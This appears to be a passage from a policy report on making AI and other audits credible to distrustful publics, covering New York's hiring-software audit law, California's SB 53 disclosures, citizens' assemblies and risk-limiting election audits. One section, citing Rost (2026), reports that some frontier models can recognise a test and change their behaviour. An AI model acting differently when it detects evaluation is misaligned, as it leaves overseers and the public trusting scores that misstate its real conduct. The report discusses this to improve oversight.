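impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

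If the software advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is traditionally a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 without breaking it, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. The students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Even among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had published an audit.

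The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It covers software only if the score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or is used to overrule a human judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether its software meets that test, and two employers can use the same product when only one may need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such software, thinks it is exempt or is hiding a bad result. The researchers named this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

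Employers also had a good reason not to publish an unfavourable audit. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but published evidence of bias could help someone win a much more expensive discrimination case. Of 386 ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many products on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits therefore probably made hiring software look fairer than it was.

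The city kept no central register of audits, and employers put them in website footers, FAQs and downloadable files. Applicants who did find an audit learned little from it, because none explained enough to help them decide whether to apply. Employers left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, which mostly affected indigenous people. Applicants also had no figures on the bias of human recruiters, so they couldn't know whether avoiding the software would help them. The law did have some effect, since one employer told the researchers it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York.

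The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

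SB 53 uses thresholds for computing power and revenue, which give companies less freedom to decide that they are exempt. Outsiders still can't measure how much computing went into a model. But when California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, the law requires it to consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered.

### Claims that an opponent can check

A company can publish a claim without giving a hostile reader any way to check whether it is true. Most of what SB 53 makes public consists of claims that such a reader would struggle to check.

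| What a company might publish | What a hostile reader would need |
|---|---|
| "We tested the model for help with biological weapons." | A second test by someone the company did not choose |
| "Outside evaluators took part." | The evaluators' own account of their access, payment and redactions |
| "We followed our safety framework." | Internal records, or an inspector who can read them |
| "We had no critical safety incidents." | Employees who can safely contradict the company |

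SB 53 helps somewhat with the last two. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It also forbids developers to punish employees responsible for managing these risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities. But only the attorney general can seek the fines, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company would probably be deterred more by the harm to its reputation if it were caught lying.

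The law also gives large developers a reason to promise little and word it vaguely, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document, which it says may go beyond legal requirements. This is a reasonable way to leave room for more ambitious promises, but promises that appear only in the voluntary policy are harder to enforce. A false statement about them might still break the law.

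A mandate could make claims easier to check by requiring exact commitments. "We test for dangerous capabilities before release" is almost impossible to disprove. A critic could much more easily check a commitment to run a named test on the final version of the model, publish the score within 30 days and let a second laboratory rerun a sample of the test. Requiring every company to report in the same format to one public register, as the researchers recommended for New York, would also expose missing reports.

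### Findings too dangerous to publish

Some evidence should stay secret, as with the government's hacking tests. A full account of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen could help someone else design one. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, companies may redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

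AI companies could also publish a redaction log that gives the length and category of every redaction, who approved it and when it will expire. There is a precedent in American freedom of information lawsuits, where courts usually require an agency that withholds records to list each item and the reason for withholding it, a practice that dates from a 1973 case. Readers of a company's log still couldn't see the missing passages, but they could notice if the company had classified half of its bad results as trade secrets.

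A few outsiders cleared to see everything could go further by reading the original and saying publicly whether the summary was fair. Evaluators inside AI companies already do something similar, but on redaction terms that the companies agreed to. A law could give reviewers access to the unredacted originals that SB 53 already makes companies keep, and protect their right to say that they disagree with a deletion. But the public would have to trust the reviewers, and someone who trusts no institution may see them as more insiders with secrets.

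Delaying the release of information requires less trust than redacting it permanently, because everyone eventually sees the evidence. Researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. Redactions in AI safety reports could also expire after a fixed period unless a regulator found that the material was still dangerous. SB 53 currently allows a company to destroy the unredacted report after five years, even if no one outside the company has read it.

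A company could also publish a digital fingerprint of the unredacted report on the day it is written. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the text, and changing even one word would produce a different code. When the report came out later, anyone could confirm that nobody had altered it. The fingerprint wouldn't prove that the report was truthful, and publication after several years would come too late for customers of a model that had since been replaced. But executives who know their opponents will one day read the original have a reason to write an honest summary.

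### When outsiders can't judge the system anyway

A company could publish everything it has on a frontier model and still not show that the model is safe. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI and argues that disclosure works only when the overseer can understand the system. Rost thinks disclosure would largely fix the secrecy around the COMPAS reoffending score, because anyone with statistical training could assess the method. Frontier models are harder to assess because some can recognise a test and change their behaviour, and reading a model's internal numbers and training records does not solve this.

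This is a serious objection to relying on published test scores. If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, a perfect score may reassure people who ought to be worried. But Rost presents the argument as a hypothesis and acknowledges that the six cases can't separate the difficulty of the technology from the weakness of the institutions, because the most advanced models in the comparison are also the ones governed by voluntary promises.

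Local Law 144 suggests that weak institutions can make disclosure fail even when the technology is easy to measure. An impact ratio takes one division to calculate, but the law still failed because employers decided whether it applied to them and nobody checked properly. COMPAS shows that even simple cases are harder than Rost implies, since having the figures did not settle the dispute about fairness.

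Inspectors can also answer many important questions about a frontier developer without understanding how its model works. They can find out whether the company ran the tests it described and reported accidents on time, and whether managers overruled the safety staff. Predicting how the model will behave is harder, but the company could publish how often the model appeared to detect that it was being tested and what the company's own experts still don't know. Publishing this might well lower trust in the company, and some of that loss would be deserved.

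## Do citizens' assemblies win over people who distrust politicians?

Most people will learn about AI safety reports second-hand, and a citizens' assembly can give them an account from people who have no career in government or industry. It can also advise on questions of value, such as how much risk from AI a society should accept. Supporters hope people who distrust politicians will listen to ordinary residents who have studied the issue.

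### From a lottery to a recommendation

Most assemblies work roughly as follows:

1. The organiser writes to thousands of randomly chosen households and asks who would be willing to take part.
2. A second draw among the volunteers picks a group, often of between 20 and 150 people, that resembles the population in age, sex, region and sometimes education.
3. Over several days or weekends, the members hear from experts and campaigners and question them.
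4. They discuss the evidence in small groups, with moderators who stop the most confident speakers from taking over.
5. They vote on recommendations and publish them, usually with reasons.
6. The government or parliament that called the assembly decides what to do with the advice.

The lottery keeps parties and lobbyists from choosing the members, but someone still has to choose the witnesses. That would be awkward for an assembly on AI, because developers employ so many of the experts. An assembly that heard only from the companies could repeat the industry's view, and one that heard only from their critics would look rigged to everyone else.

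### The people in the room

Taking part often changes how people see politics and each other. In 2019, America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to Texas for four days to discuss immigration, health care and other divisive subjects. Republicans and Democrats left with warmer feelings about each other, and the share of participants who thought American democracy was working well rose from 30% to 60%. Studies in other countries have also found that participants trust politics more afterwards.

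We can infer little about everyone else from these gains. *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2024) reports surveys of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Ireland and Finland. Fewer than 5% said they had ever taken part in such a body, and even that is probably too high, given how few places there are. An assembly can affect national opinion only if people who weren't there hear about it and think better of the decision as a result.

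Hearing about a citizens' assembly may not be enough to win people over. *A citizens' assembly can build trust*, an article on a German website about assemblies, describes a citizens' jury that became well known in its small municipality. The jury changed attitudes to political compromise, but people's sense that they could influence politics and their willingness to get involved stayed largely the same.

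### How losers reacted in Ireland

The most useful experiment on the wider public comes from Ireland, where assemblies helped prepare the way for referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. For *Scaling Up?* (2022), Germann, Marien and Muradova asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week. They then told each respondent about an imaginary decision on the proposal that went against that person's view.

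The researchers randomly varied two parts of the story. A third of respondents read that no assembly had taken part, a third that an assembly had agreed with them but been overruled, and a third that an assembly had recommended the outcome they disliked and got its way. Separately, half read that parliament made the final decision and half that voters made it in a referendum. Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result.

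When parliament decided alone, losers rated the fairness of the process at about 4.8 and their willingness to accept the result at about 5.6. The table shows how much each change added to these ratings.

| | Perceived fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly whose advice was followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly whose advice was overruled | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| Referendum instead of a vote in parliament | +1.47 | +1.15 |

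An assembly made people on the losing side more willing to accept the decision only if the authorities followed its advice. It made no difference whether politicians or voters overruled the assembly. Even an assembly whose advice was followed increased acceptance less than a referendum did, probably because a referendum gives every voter a say. Referendums are little help with AI in the United States, which has no national ones, though some states could put a licensing law to a vote.

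The gains in perceived fairness and acceptance came from people with little trust in politicians. Germann and colleagues compared respondents who rated their trust at 5 or below on a 0–10 scale with those who rated it 6 or above. Among the more trusting group, an assembly changed neither perceived fairness nor acceptance, even when its advice was followed. Among the less trusting group, an assembly's involvement and whether the authorities listened to it both made a large difference. This is the best evidence that assemblies can reach the people who most need persuading. But the comparison relies on smaller groups, and someone who answers 5 may be lukewarm about politicians rather than deeply alienated.

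The experiment also can't separate two possible explanations. Every respondent lost, so whenever the authorities followed the assembly, it had disagreed with the respondent. Losers may have accepted the result more readily because the authorities had respected the process, or because they had learned that a group of informed fellow citizens took the other side. Respondents in all the groups were equally likely to change their minds about basic income, so the assembly didn't simply convert them, but it could still have made their defeat seem more reasonable.

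Many respondents also forgot what they had just read. About 22% couldn't say correctly whether an assembly had taken part, and 40% got the final decision wrong. The experiment's results were similar among those who remembered everything. Outside an experiment, even fewer people would notice an assembly, because news of it competes with everything else.

### Doubts among American voters

American evidence is less encouraging. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (Már and Gastil, 2021) examines the Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in Oregon. A panel of about 20 residents spends several days studying a ballot proposal, then writes a one-page statement for voters. Trial panels in 2018 studied a housing bond in the Portland area, hospital staffing in Massachusetts and rent control in California.

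The researchers asked people in the three places how far they would trust randomly selected groups with various tasks. Average trust was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for each task at least a third of respondents were unsure. Only 25% would trust such a group to make decisions for the wider public, while 39% would not. Republicans were modestly less trusting than Democrats. Poorer people, younger people and people of colour were slightly more trusting than others. This surprised the researchers, who had expected disadvantaged groups to fear that richer and more confident members would dominate.

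Telling people how the panel worked did not help. Már and Gastil gave 554 Californians descriptions that randomly included or left out the lottery, the four days of discussion, the independent experts and the advocates for each side. None of these details raised trust, and mentioning the advocates lowered it by 0.04. That drop is tiny, and one significant result among a dozen tests could easily be due to chance. Still, the result does not support the expectation that a balanced list of witnesses will reassure sceptics. The effect looked larger among Republicans, but the difference between the parties was not statistically significant.

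Yet some of the panels' statements changed how people planned to vote. In the Portland area, 54% of those who saw only the official voter pamphlet supported the housing bond and 27% opposed it. Among those who also read the panel's statement, 36% supported it and 49% opposed it. In California, the statement turned a clear lead for opponents of rent control into a tie, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. In Massachusetts, the statement did not change voting plans but improved people's knowledge of the facts.

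People who distrusted such panels seemed to respond to the statements about as much as people who trusted them. Each Portland group had fewer than 75 people, so this finding needs to be replicated. It is plausible, though, because a reader can find an argument useful without thinking that the panel that wrote it has any right to rule. A citizens' assembly on AI might help people judge a proposed licensing standard even if they would never let the assembly set it.

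### Advice is welcome, binding decisions less so

People in all three countries that Goldberg and colleagues surveyed preferred assemblies to advise rather than make binding decisions. The researchers showed each respondent five pairs of imaginary assemblies that differed at random in nine features, and asked which they preferred in each pair. Respondents were about 4 percentage points less likely to choose an assembly that could make binding decisions than one that advised elected officials. They were nearly 6 points more likely to choose one that mixed politicians with citizens than one made up of citizens alone. They also preferred members drawn by lot, larger groups and recommendations backed by a clear majority.

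Respondents who distrusted politicians were more open to assemblies that worked independently of government, but on the whole they did not want the assemblies' decisions to be binding. Those who trusted politicians rated assemblies as a slightly more appropriate way to involve citizens in politics than distrustful respondents did.

Trust in fellow citizens mattered more. It tends to go together with trust in politicians, though only weakly, so not everyone who dislikes politicians will support an assembly. The most likely supporters are the roughly 28% of respondents who combined relatively low trust in politics with relatively high trust in ordinary citizens. In Finland especially, they were more open to binding powers and warier of assemblies the government had initiated. No such difference appeared in the United States.

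An assembly may also struggle with people who have strong views on the subject. In 2019, after an assembly on whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland, researchers surveyed 932 people there. *The perceived legitimacy of deliberative minipublics*, by Van Dijk, Turkenburg and Pow, reports that the most polarised people rated the assembly and its outcome 0.3 to 1.1 points lower than others did on scales from 0 to 10. Their average ratings were still close to or above the midpoint. That is a fairly good result in such a divided place, but little was at stake. Academics had organised the assembly, the media ignored it, and it reported its members' opinions without recommending anything. A government's assembly on whether to ban a popular AI product would probably provoke stronger feelings.

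### What the assembly says matters more than how it works

A Finnish experiment had a similar result to the American one. In April 2021 Finland's environment ministry had a jury of 33 citizens comment on its climate plans. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, described the jury to almost 3,000 people in 16 ways. Overall trust was no different when the description mentioned the university researchers who ran the jury, the care taken to make it representative or the experts its members had questioned. Reading an extract from the jury's advice, with its reasons, raised trust by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

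The researchers had chosen an agreeable extract, which recommended making climate-friendly food cheaper through compensation and lower taxes and opposed artificially raising the price of any food. The extract raised trust among people who opposed stronger climate action, but the study could not establish that it raised their trust more than other people's. A recommendation to tax meat might have lowered trust among these opponents.

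These findings can be reconciled. A distrustful person may doubt that a citizens' assembly would do much good, but still think a decision made with one is fairer than one made by politicians alone. Someone who trusts parliament already considers its decisions fair, so involving an assembly makes little difference. That would explain why distrustful people were slightly less favourable towards assemblies in the three-country study, but an assembly made the most difference to them in the Irish one.

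Familiarity probably matters too. Around two-thirds of Irish voters had heard of their national assembly, and some of its advice had led to famous changes in the law. About half of the American respondents in the three-country study had never heard of citizens' assemblies. Reading that members are chosen by lottery and hear from experts may mean little to people who have never seen an assembly achieve anything.

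The effects are also small, mostly under one point on a ten-point scale, and none of these experiments concerned AI. The results suggest that a well-run assembly whose advice is followed could make some distrustful people readier to accept an AI rule they dislike, but would not turn many opponents into supporters. The Finnish and American results also suggest spending a limited publicity budget on a short, readable version of the recommendations and the reasons for them, rather than on explaining the lottery.

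### The people who decline

The people an assembly most needs to win over are often the least likely to join it. Someone who thinks all politicians are dishonest has little reason to give up several weekends to advise them. In 2019 the organisers of Britain's climate assembly wrote to 30,000 households, and fewer than 2,000 people offered to take part. People who accept such invitations tend to be better educated and more interested in politics than those who don't.

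Luxembourg's government held a climate assembly in 2022, and researchers compared its members with the population:

| | Assembly members | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the government | 80% | 60% |
| Very interested in politics | 43% | 24% |
| Educated to upper secondary level at most | 36% | 46% |

The members also cared more about the environment than the population did. Some 77% of them put protecting it ahead of jobs and economic opportunities, while 51% of the population put the economy first. An assembly on AI could be skewed in the same way if it attracted mainly people who were already worried about AI, or mainly people who enjoyed using it.

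The researchers gave some of these figures, one at a time, to a sample of Luxembourg's residents and asked whether they would accept the recommendations of a similar assembly. On average the information made no difference, but it did affect people whose expectations it contradicted. Those who had been sceptical of the assembly became more willing to accept its advice when they learned it had the right proportion of Luxembourg nationals and foreigners. Their average score rose from 5.9 to 6.4 out of 10. Those who had liked the assembly became less willing when they learned it had too many government supporters or too few people with little education.

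The researchers made many comparisons between small groups, so some of these differences may be due to chance. If they are real, organisers who publish an assembly's make-up can win over a few sceptics when it is balanced, but will disappoint some of their own supporters when it isn't. *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (Germann, 2025) finds that an assembly can lose legitimacy when people learn it is unrepresentative.

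Organisers can reduce the imbalance by paying members, covering childcare costs and visiting people who don't answer letters. They can also balance the group by opinion as well as by age and sex, as the British climate assembly did with concern about climate change. An assembly on AI could reserve places for people who distrust the government and people who distrust AI companies, in proportion to their shares of the public. But organisers can only choose among people who agree to come, and distrustful people who volunteer for a government assembly may not be typical of those who refuse.

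### Assemblies on AI

Assemblies that have discussed AI have generally had no power over the companies that develop it. In early 2024, when Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss how the EU should handle AI. They could only advise. EU negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel's report could influence how governments applied the law or what they did next, but had little chance of changing the law itself.

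A narrower British exercise had a clearer result. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, helped commission two citizens' juries of 18 people each to consider when an AI system should have to explain its decisions, even if that made it less accurate. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy in medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke, but cared more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. In guidance published the following year with the Alan Turing Institute, the regulator also treated the need for an explanation as dependent on context. The guidance isn't binding, but the juries had answered a specific question for a regulator that was about to write advice on it.

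Companies can hold such events too. In 2023 Meta and researchers at Stanford University organised online discussions of AI chatbots among more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants could not require Meta to change anything. A company may learn a lot this way, but people who distrust it have good reason to ask who chose the questions.

Organisers have also taken the idea to French-speaking Switzerland and to Snohomish County in Washington State. In both places, it is hard to find an authority that can act on the advice. French-speaking Switzerland has no parliament or government of its own, so recommendations have to go to several cantons or to the national government. An American county can decide how its own offices, police and social services use AI, but it can't license a frontier model. Residents may still find an assembly about their own county's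 use of AI more credible, because they can see whether anything changes.

Another proposal is for a standing UK assembly on AI, which could return to the subject as models improved and check what ministers had done with its earlier advice. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent system since 2019. A council of 24 former assembly members chooses subjects for new assemblies and follows up their recommendations. The regional parliament has to debate the recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects. The region has fewer than 80,000 inhabitants, and the system would be harder to run in a country of nearly 70 million. Unless Parliament protected a British assembly by law, a minister could close it as easily as they could close the AI Security Institute.

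Even a standing assembly would be too slow to rule on individual models, because members need weeks to learn a subject. It would be better suited to advising on the standard that a licensing authority applies, with scientists doing the testing.

### When governments ignore the advice

France is the best-known warning. In 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron set up a convention of 150 citizens to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". According to figures that Germann and colleagues cite, the government rejected 53% of the recommendations and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%. The government's own count was more favourable. The members met again in early 2021 to rate the government's response, and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

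Polls in 2020 found majority public support for the convention's main measures, except a lower speed limit on motorways. The government therefore disappointed both the members and many people who agreed with them, after a promise that had raised unusually high expectations.

Governments sometimes have good reasons to reject an assembly's advice. Its members may misjudge the cost of a proposal, and voters didn't elect them. In the Irish experiment, overruling an assembly once did not leave losers any angrier than having no assembly. But in a Belgian experiment on transport policy, Germann notes, ignoring an assembly could leave people with a lower opinion of the decision than having no assembly. The damage was greater when the authorities ignored both of two recommendations than when they ignored one. Nobody has yet tested what happens when a government ignores one assembly after another.

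Holding a referendum doesn't guarantee that an assembly's advice is adopted either. In British Columbia, 58% of voters backed a citizens' assembly's new electoral system in 2005, short of the 60% the government required. In Ireland, an assembly recommended replacing a constitutional clause about women's duties in the home with an obligation on the state to support carers. The government put a weaker version to a referendum in 2024, and 74% of voters rejected it. Some opposed any change, and others thought the new wording did too little for carers.

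Before calling an assembly on AI, a government could reduce the risk of disappointment by saying which decisions are still open. The Belgian panel, for instance, could have been asked about enforcement of the AI Act once its text was settled. The government could also promise to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date and explain any refusal. This promise would be a small burden for a government that meant to use the advice, and it would give distrustful people something definite to check.

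## Can an audit convince people who believe the result was rigged?

American election officials have spent years trying to prove a result to people who think the officials cheated. Most Republicans came to doubt the 2020 presidential election, even though officials counted the votes correctly, as *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) confirms. A body that passes or fails an AI model could face an equally hostile public, and election audits have given researchers more evidence about such an audience than any other kind of audit.

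The comparison between election audits and AI audits has a serious limit. People can check an election result by counting the paper ballots, if they are intact, but there is no equivalent count for an AI model's safety, which depends on what users will ask the model, what attackers will invent and how much harm people will tolerate. If an election audit fails to persuade people, an AI audit is unlikely to do better.

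### How a risk-limiting audit works

In a risk-limiting audit, officials check randomly chosen paper ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won, or until they have counted every ballot. The statistician Philip Stark introduced the method in 2008, and officials have since used it in several American states and in Denmark. Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Indian Elections*, explain how it could work in India. A common version has six steps:

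1. Voters mark a paper ballot or check a printed slip. Officials store the paper securely and confirm that none is missing.
2. The law sets a risk limit, such as 5%. If the reported winner actually lost, this is the highest chance that the audit will fail to correct the result.
3. Officials commit themselves to a record of how the machines read each ballot, before anyone knows which ballots they will check.
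4. Officials roll ten-sided dice in public. The numbers form a seed, which a published computer program turns into a list of ballots. Anyone can run the program with the same seed and get the same list.
5. Staff find those ballots, read them by eye and compare them with the machines' record.
6. Officials stop if the evidence is strong enough. If not, they draw more ballots, and if necessary they count them all by hand and correct the result.

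The first step, checking that the paper ballots are reliable, matters most. Mohanty and colleagues call an audit of unreliable paper "security theater", because even a perfect sample of tampered ballots would confirm the wrong winner.

### Why a sample can be so small

Mark Lindeman and Stark published a simple stopping rule in 2012, which Mohanty and colleagues restate. Officials can stop after checking n ballots if

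n ≥ (2γ/μ) × [o₁ ln(1/(1 − 1/(2γ))) + o₂ ln(1/(1 − 1/γ)) − u₁ ln(1 + 1/(2γ)) − u₂ ln(1 + 1/γ) − ln α]

- α is the risk limit.
- μ is the winner's margin in votes divided by the total number of ballots.
- o₁ and o₂ are the numbers of sampled ballots on which the machine overstated the margin by one vote or by two. A two-vote error means that it read a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner.
- u₁ and u₂ are the numbers of ballots on which it understated the margin by one vote or by two.
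- γ is a constant, at least 1, that officials fix beforehand. Lindeman and Stark suggest 1.03905. If γ were exactly 1, a single two-vote overstatement would force a full count.

Suppose a million people vote in a two-candidate election, and officials audit the result with a 5% risk limit. The table shows how many ballots they must check if the winner leads by 10 percentage points or by half a point.

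| | Wide margin | Narrow margin |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's lead in votes | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| μ | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Ballots to check if the sample has no errors | 63 | 1,246 |
| If one ballot overstates the margin by one vote | 76 | 1,518 |
| If one ballot overstates the margin by two votes | 131 | 2,609 |

The course notes *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* derive the rule from the fact that misreading one ballot can change the margin by at most two votes. So if a 10-point win is false, the machines must have misread at least 5% of the ballots. The chance of drawing 59 ballots at random without finding a misread one would be 0.95^59, which is just under 5%. The rule requires a few more than 59 because of the allowance for errors in γ.

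The number of ballots an audit needs to check depends on the margin as a share of all ballots cast. Checking 63 ballots is enough for a 10-point win, whether in a small city or a large country.

When a voting system can't export a record of each ballot, officials can check whether a sample of ballots favours the reported winner, but they need a much larger sample when the race is close. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) calculates that, for a 90% chance of finishing in one round, an established version of this method would have needed 99 ballots to audit the 2016 presidential result in California and 65,051 in Florida.

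### Sound statistics that people doubt

Voters may find such small samples hard to believe. In *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits*, Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021) asked 105 people in the United States about an imaginary election with about three million votes. At first, 70% said a risk-limiting audit would, or might, strengthen their confidence in the result. After learning how many ballots the auditors would check, only 44% did. The typical respondent wanted about 7% of the ballots checked, but the real samples were all below 0.1%. The study was small and had no comparison group, but the doubt is understandable because most people have never learned why 63 ballots can be enough.

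The campaign group Verified Voting (2025) cites a national survey in which 61% of voters wanted these audits in their state after learning about them, and 14% did not. But MIT Election Data and Science Lab's *Election Audits* (2023) notes that research had not yet produced strong evidence that audits improve voters' confidence.

In the working paper *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* (2023), Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues tested this with 2,000 Americans. Telling people only that an audit had confirmed the result of an imaginary presidential election did not increase their confidence. Also telling them the size of the discrepancy it found made them slightly more confident that the right candidate had won, and a discrepancy of 1% of votes worked about as well as one of 0.02%. This extra information did not make them more confident that the election was secure or that officials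 had counted votes as intended.

In a second experiment, Jaffe and colleagues asked people to choose between audited elections that differed in several features. Publishing the audit's results helped most, and keeping them from the public did the most harm. People also preferred audits that checked 10% of ballots to those that checked 1%. Whether the audit found 0, 10 or 100 discrepancies made no consistent difference, which suggests that auditors of any kind can admit small errors without losing public trust.

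Two other tests had different results on whether describing an audit helps. The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence initial findings* reports a survey of more than 6,000 Americans just before the 2024 election. Pictures explaining one local audit raised confidence in that place's elections but not in state or national ones. A picture of the audit's steps worked better than a picture of its results, and independents responded more than Republicans or Democrats. *Three Years After the Insurrection, Voters Are Not Confident About Election Security*, by the progressive pollster Data for Progress, found that overall confidence in future elections hardly changed after people read about audits and voter lists. Confidence began at 82% among Democrats and 32% among Republicans. Data for Progress asked about elections in general, which may explain the difference between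 the two tests.

Outside observers can also help if people respect them. After Tunisia's 2014 parliamentary election, the political scientists Sarah Bush and Lauren Prather told people about favourable verdicts from different observer groups. The verdicts raised the election's credibility most when they came from groups that Tunisians considered capable and unbiased, which were not necessarily the groups with the best methods.

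### Officials who speak against their own side

*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of answering claims of fraud. One was to quote people who accepted a result that had hurt their own side. The other, prebunking, was to explain before an election how officials protect it, so that people would know the facts when they heard a false rumour.

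The first experiment involved 3,772 Americans shortly before the 2022 midterm elections. One group read about Republican judges, governors and officials who had accepted Joe Biden's victory in 2020. A second group read a warning about false rumours and an explanation of safeguards for postal votes, drop boxes and voting machines. A third read about unrelated subjects. Among Republicans, 32.5% of the third group thought Biden was the rightful winner, compared with 43.8% of those who had read about officials from their own party and 38.5% of those who had read about the safeguards.

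When the researchers surveyed people again in December and January, they mostly could not detect the effects of the Republican officials' statements. The explanation's effect lasted somewhat better, since its readers still believed in December that there had been less fraud. But fewer people answered the later surveys, which made any remaining effect harder to detect, and the researchers could not show that either effect had shrunk.

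They ran a similar experiment with 2,949 Brazilians in February 2023. President Jair Bolsonaro had lost the 2022 election after repeatedly calling the voting machines insecure, and his supporters had stormed the country's Congress. Brazil's machines keep no paper record that officials could audit, so the government could offer only explanations and endorsements. Among the third of respondents who felt warmest towards Bolsonaro, confidence in the election was 20.0% in the comparison group, 28.5% among those who read that his allies, including his son, had accepted the result, and 28.2% among those who read about the safeguards. Reading about the safeguards had a better effect than reading about his allies on most of the other measures. They did not measure how long these effects lasted.

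A third experiment, in the United States, suggests that officials should leave out the warning that politically motivated groups might mislead people. The warning made the explanation less effective among Republicans, perhaps because it sounded partisan. The share of Republicans who believed false claims about elections fell from 41.3% to 19.7% without the warning, but only to 24.4% with it. Yet the explanation without the warning did not raise confidence in the 2022 election, since 86.8% of respondents were confident whether or not they had read it. That left little room for improvement, but people can evidently learn that a rumour is false without becoming more confident in the election.

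Quoting officials who speak against their own side also has a practical weakness. Carey and colleagues note that these officials may lose standing with their party, and with it their power to persuade. Stephen Richer, the Republican who oversaw voter registration and postal voting in Maricopa County, Arizona, publicly defended the 2020 count and lost his party's primary in 2024. An explanation of safeguards depends less on anyone's reputation, but someone still has to publish it, and the federal agency that wrote the American text no longer helps states answer election rumours.

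All the participants had to read the messages and answer questions to check that they had. Scientific American's *Voting Integrity Messages Fight Misinformation in the Lab* reports that outside experts doubt how well the approach would work in ordinary life, where people can scroll past such messages.

### Paying sceptics to study the evidence

A much longer course of lessons had a larger effect. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026) recruited 871 conservative Republicans in the four days before the 2024 election. Half worked through about 24 short lessons on elections, with quizzes and an AI tutor to answer questions. The lessons debunked false claims from both parties, including the Democratic claim that Donald Trump's campaign had worked with Russia to alter vote totals in 2016.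 The other half studied the branches of government in the same way. Participants earned $8.85 on average, some of which depended on what they learned but none on what they believed.

The researchers measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how much more confident people became than those who had studied the branches of government.

| | Immediately | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
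| US elections in general, everyone | +9.6 | +3.6 |
| US elections in general, people who began below 50 | +14.7 | +4.5 |
| The 2020 election, everyone | +10.9 | +3.4 |
| The 2020 election, people who began below 50 | +15.2 | +5.1 |

The lessons worked better on distrustful people than on the group as a whole, which is good evidence that such people can be reached. They also worked better on participants who knew a lot about politics, though one might expect them to be the best at arguing the facts away. Earlier, shorter attempts to raise confidence, including fact-checks of Trump's claims, had mostly failed.

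About a third of the effect on distrustful people remained after two weeks. That estimate is cautious because the researchers assumed that anyone who missed the second survey had returned to their old opinion. But people who agree to a long study may be more open to new facts than other Republicans, and no government could pay millions of voters to take a course.

### Winning and losing

People's confidence depends more on whether their candidate wins than on any of these messages. Carey and colleagues cite surveys from 2020 in which, after the election, confidence in the national count rose from 61% to 88% among Trump's opponents and fell from 56% to 28% among his supporters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *As Trump attacks election outcome, Americans are less confident in the vote* (2020), Democrats' confidence in the count then averaged 79 out of 100, and Republicans' averaged 34.

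The next table sets these changes beside the effects of the messages. The questions differed, so the comparison is only rough.

| What happened | Who | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their side won in 2020 | Trump's opponents | Confident in the count | 61% | 88% |
| Their side lost in 2020 | Trump's supporters | Confident in the count | 56% | 28% |
| Read about Republicans who accepted the result | Republicans | Biden was the rightful winner | 32.5% | 43.8% |
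| Read about safeguards | Republicans | Biden was the rightful winner | 32.5% | 38.5% |
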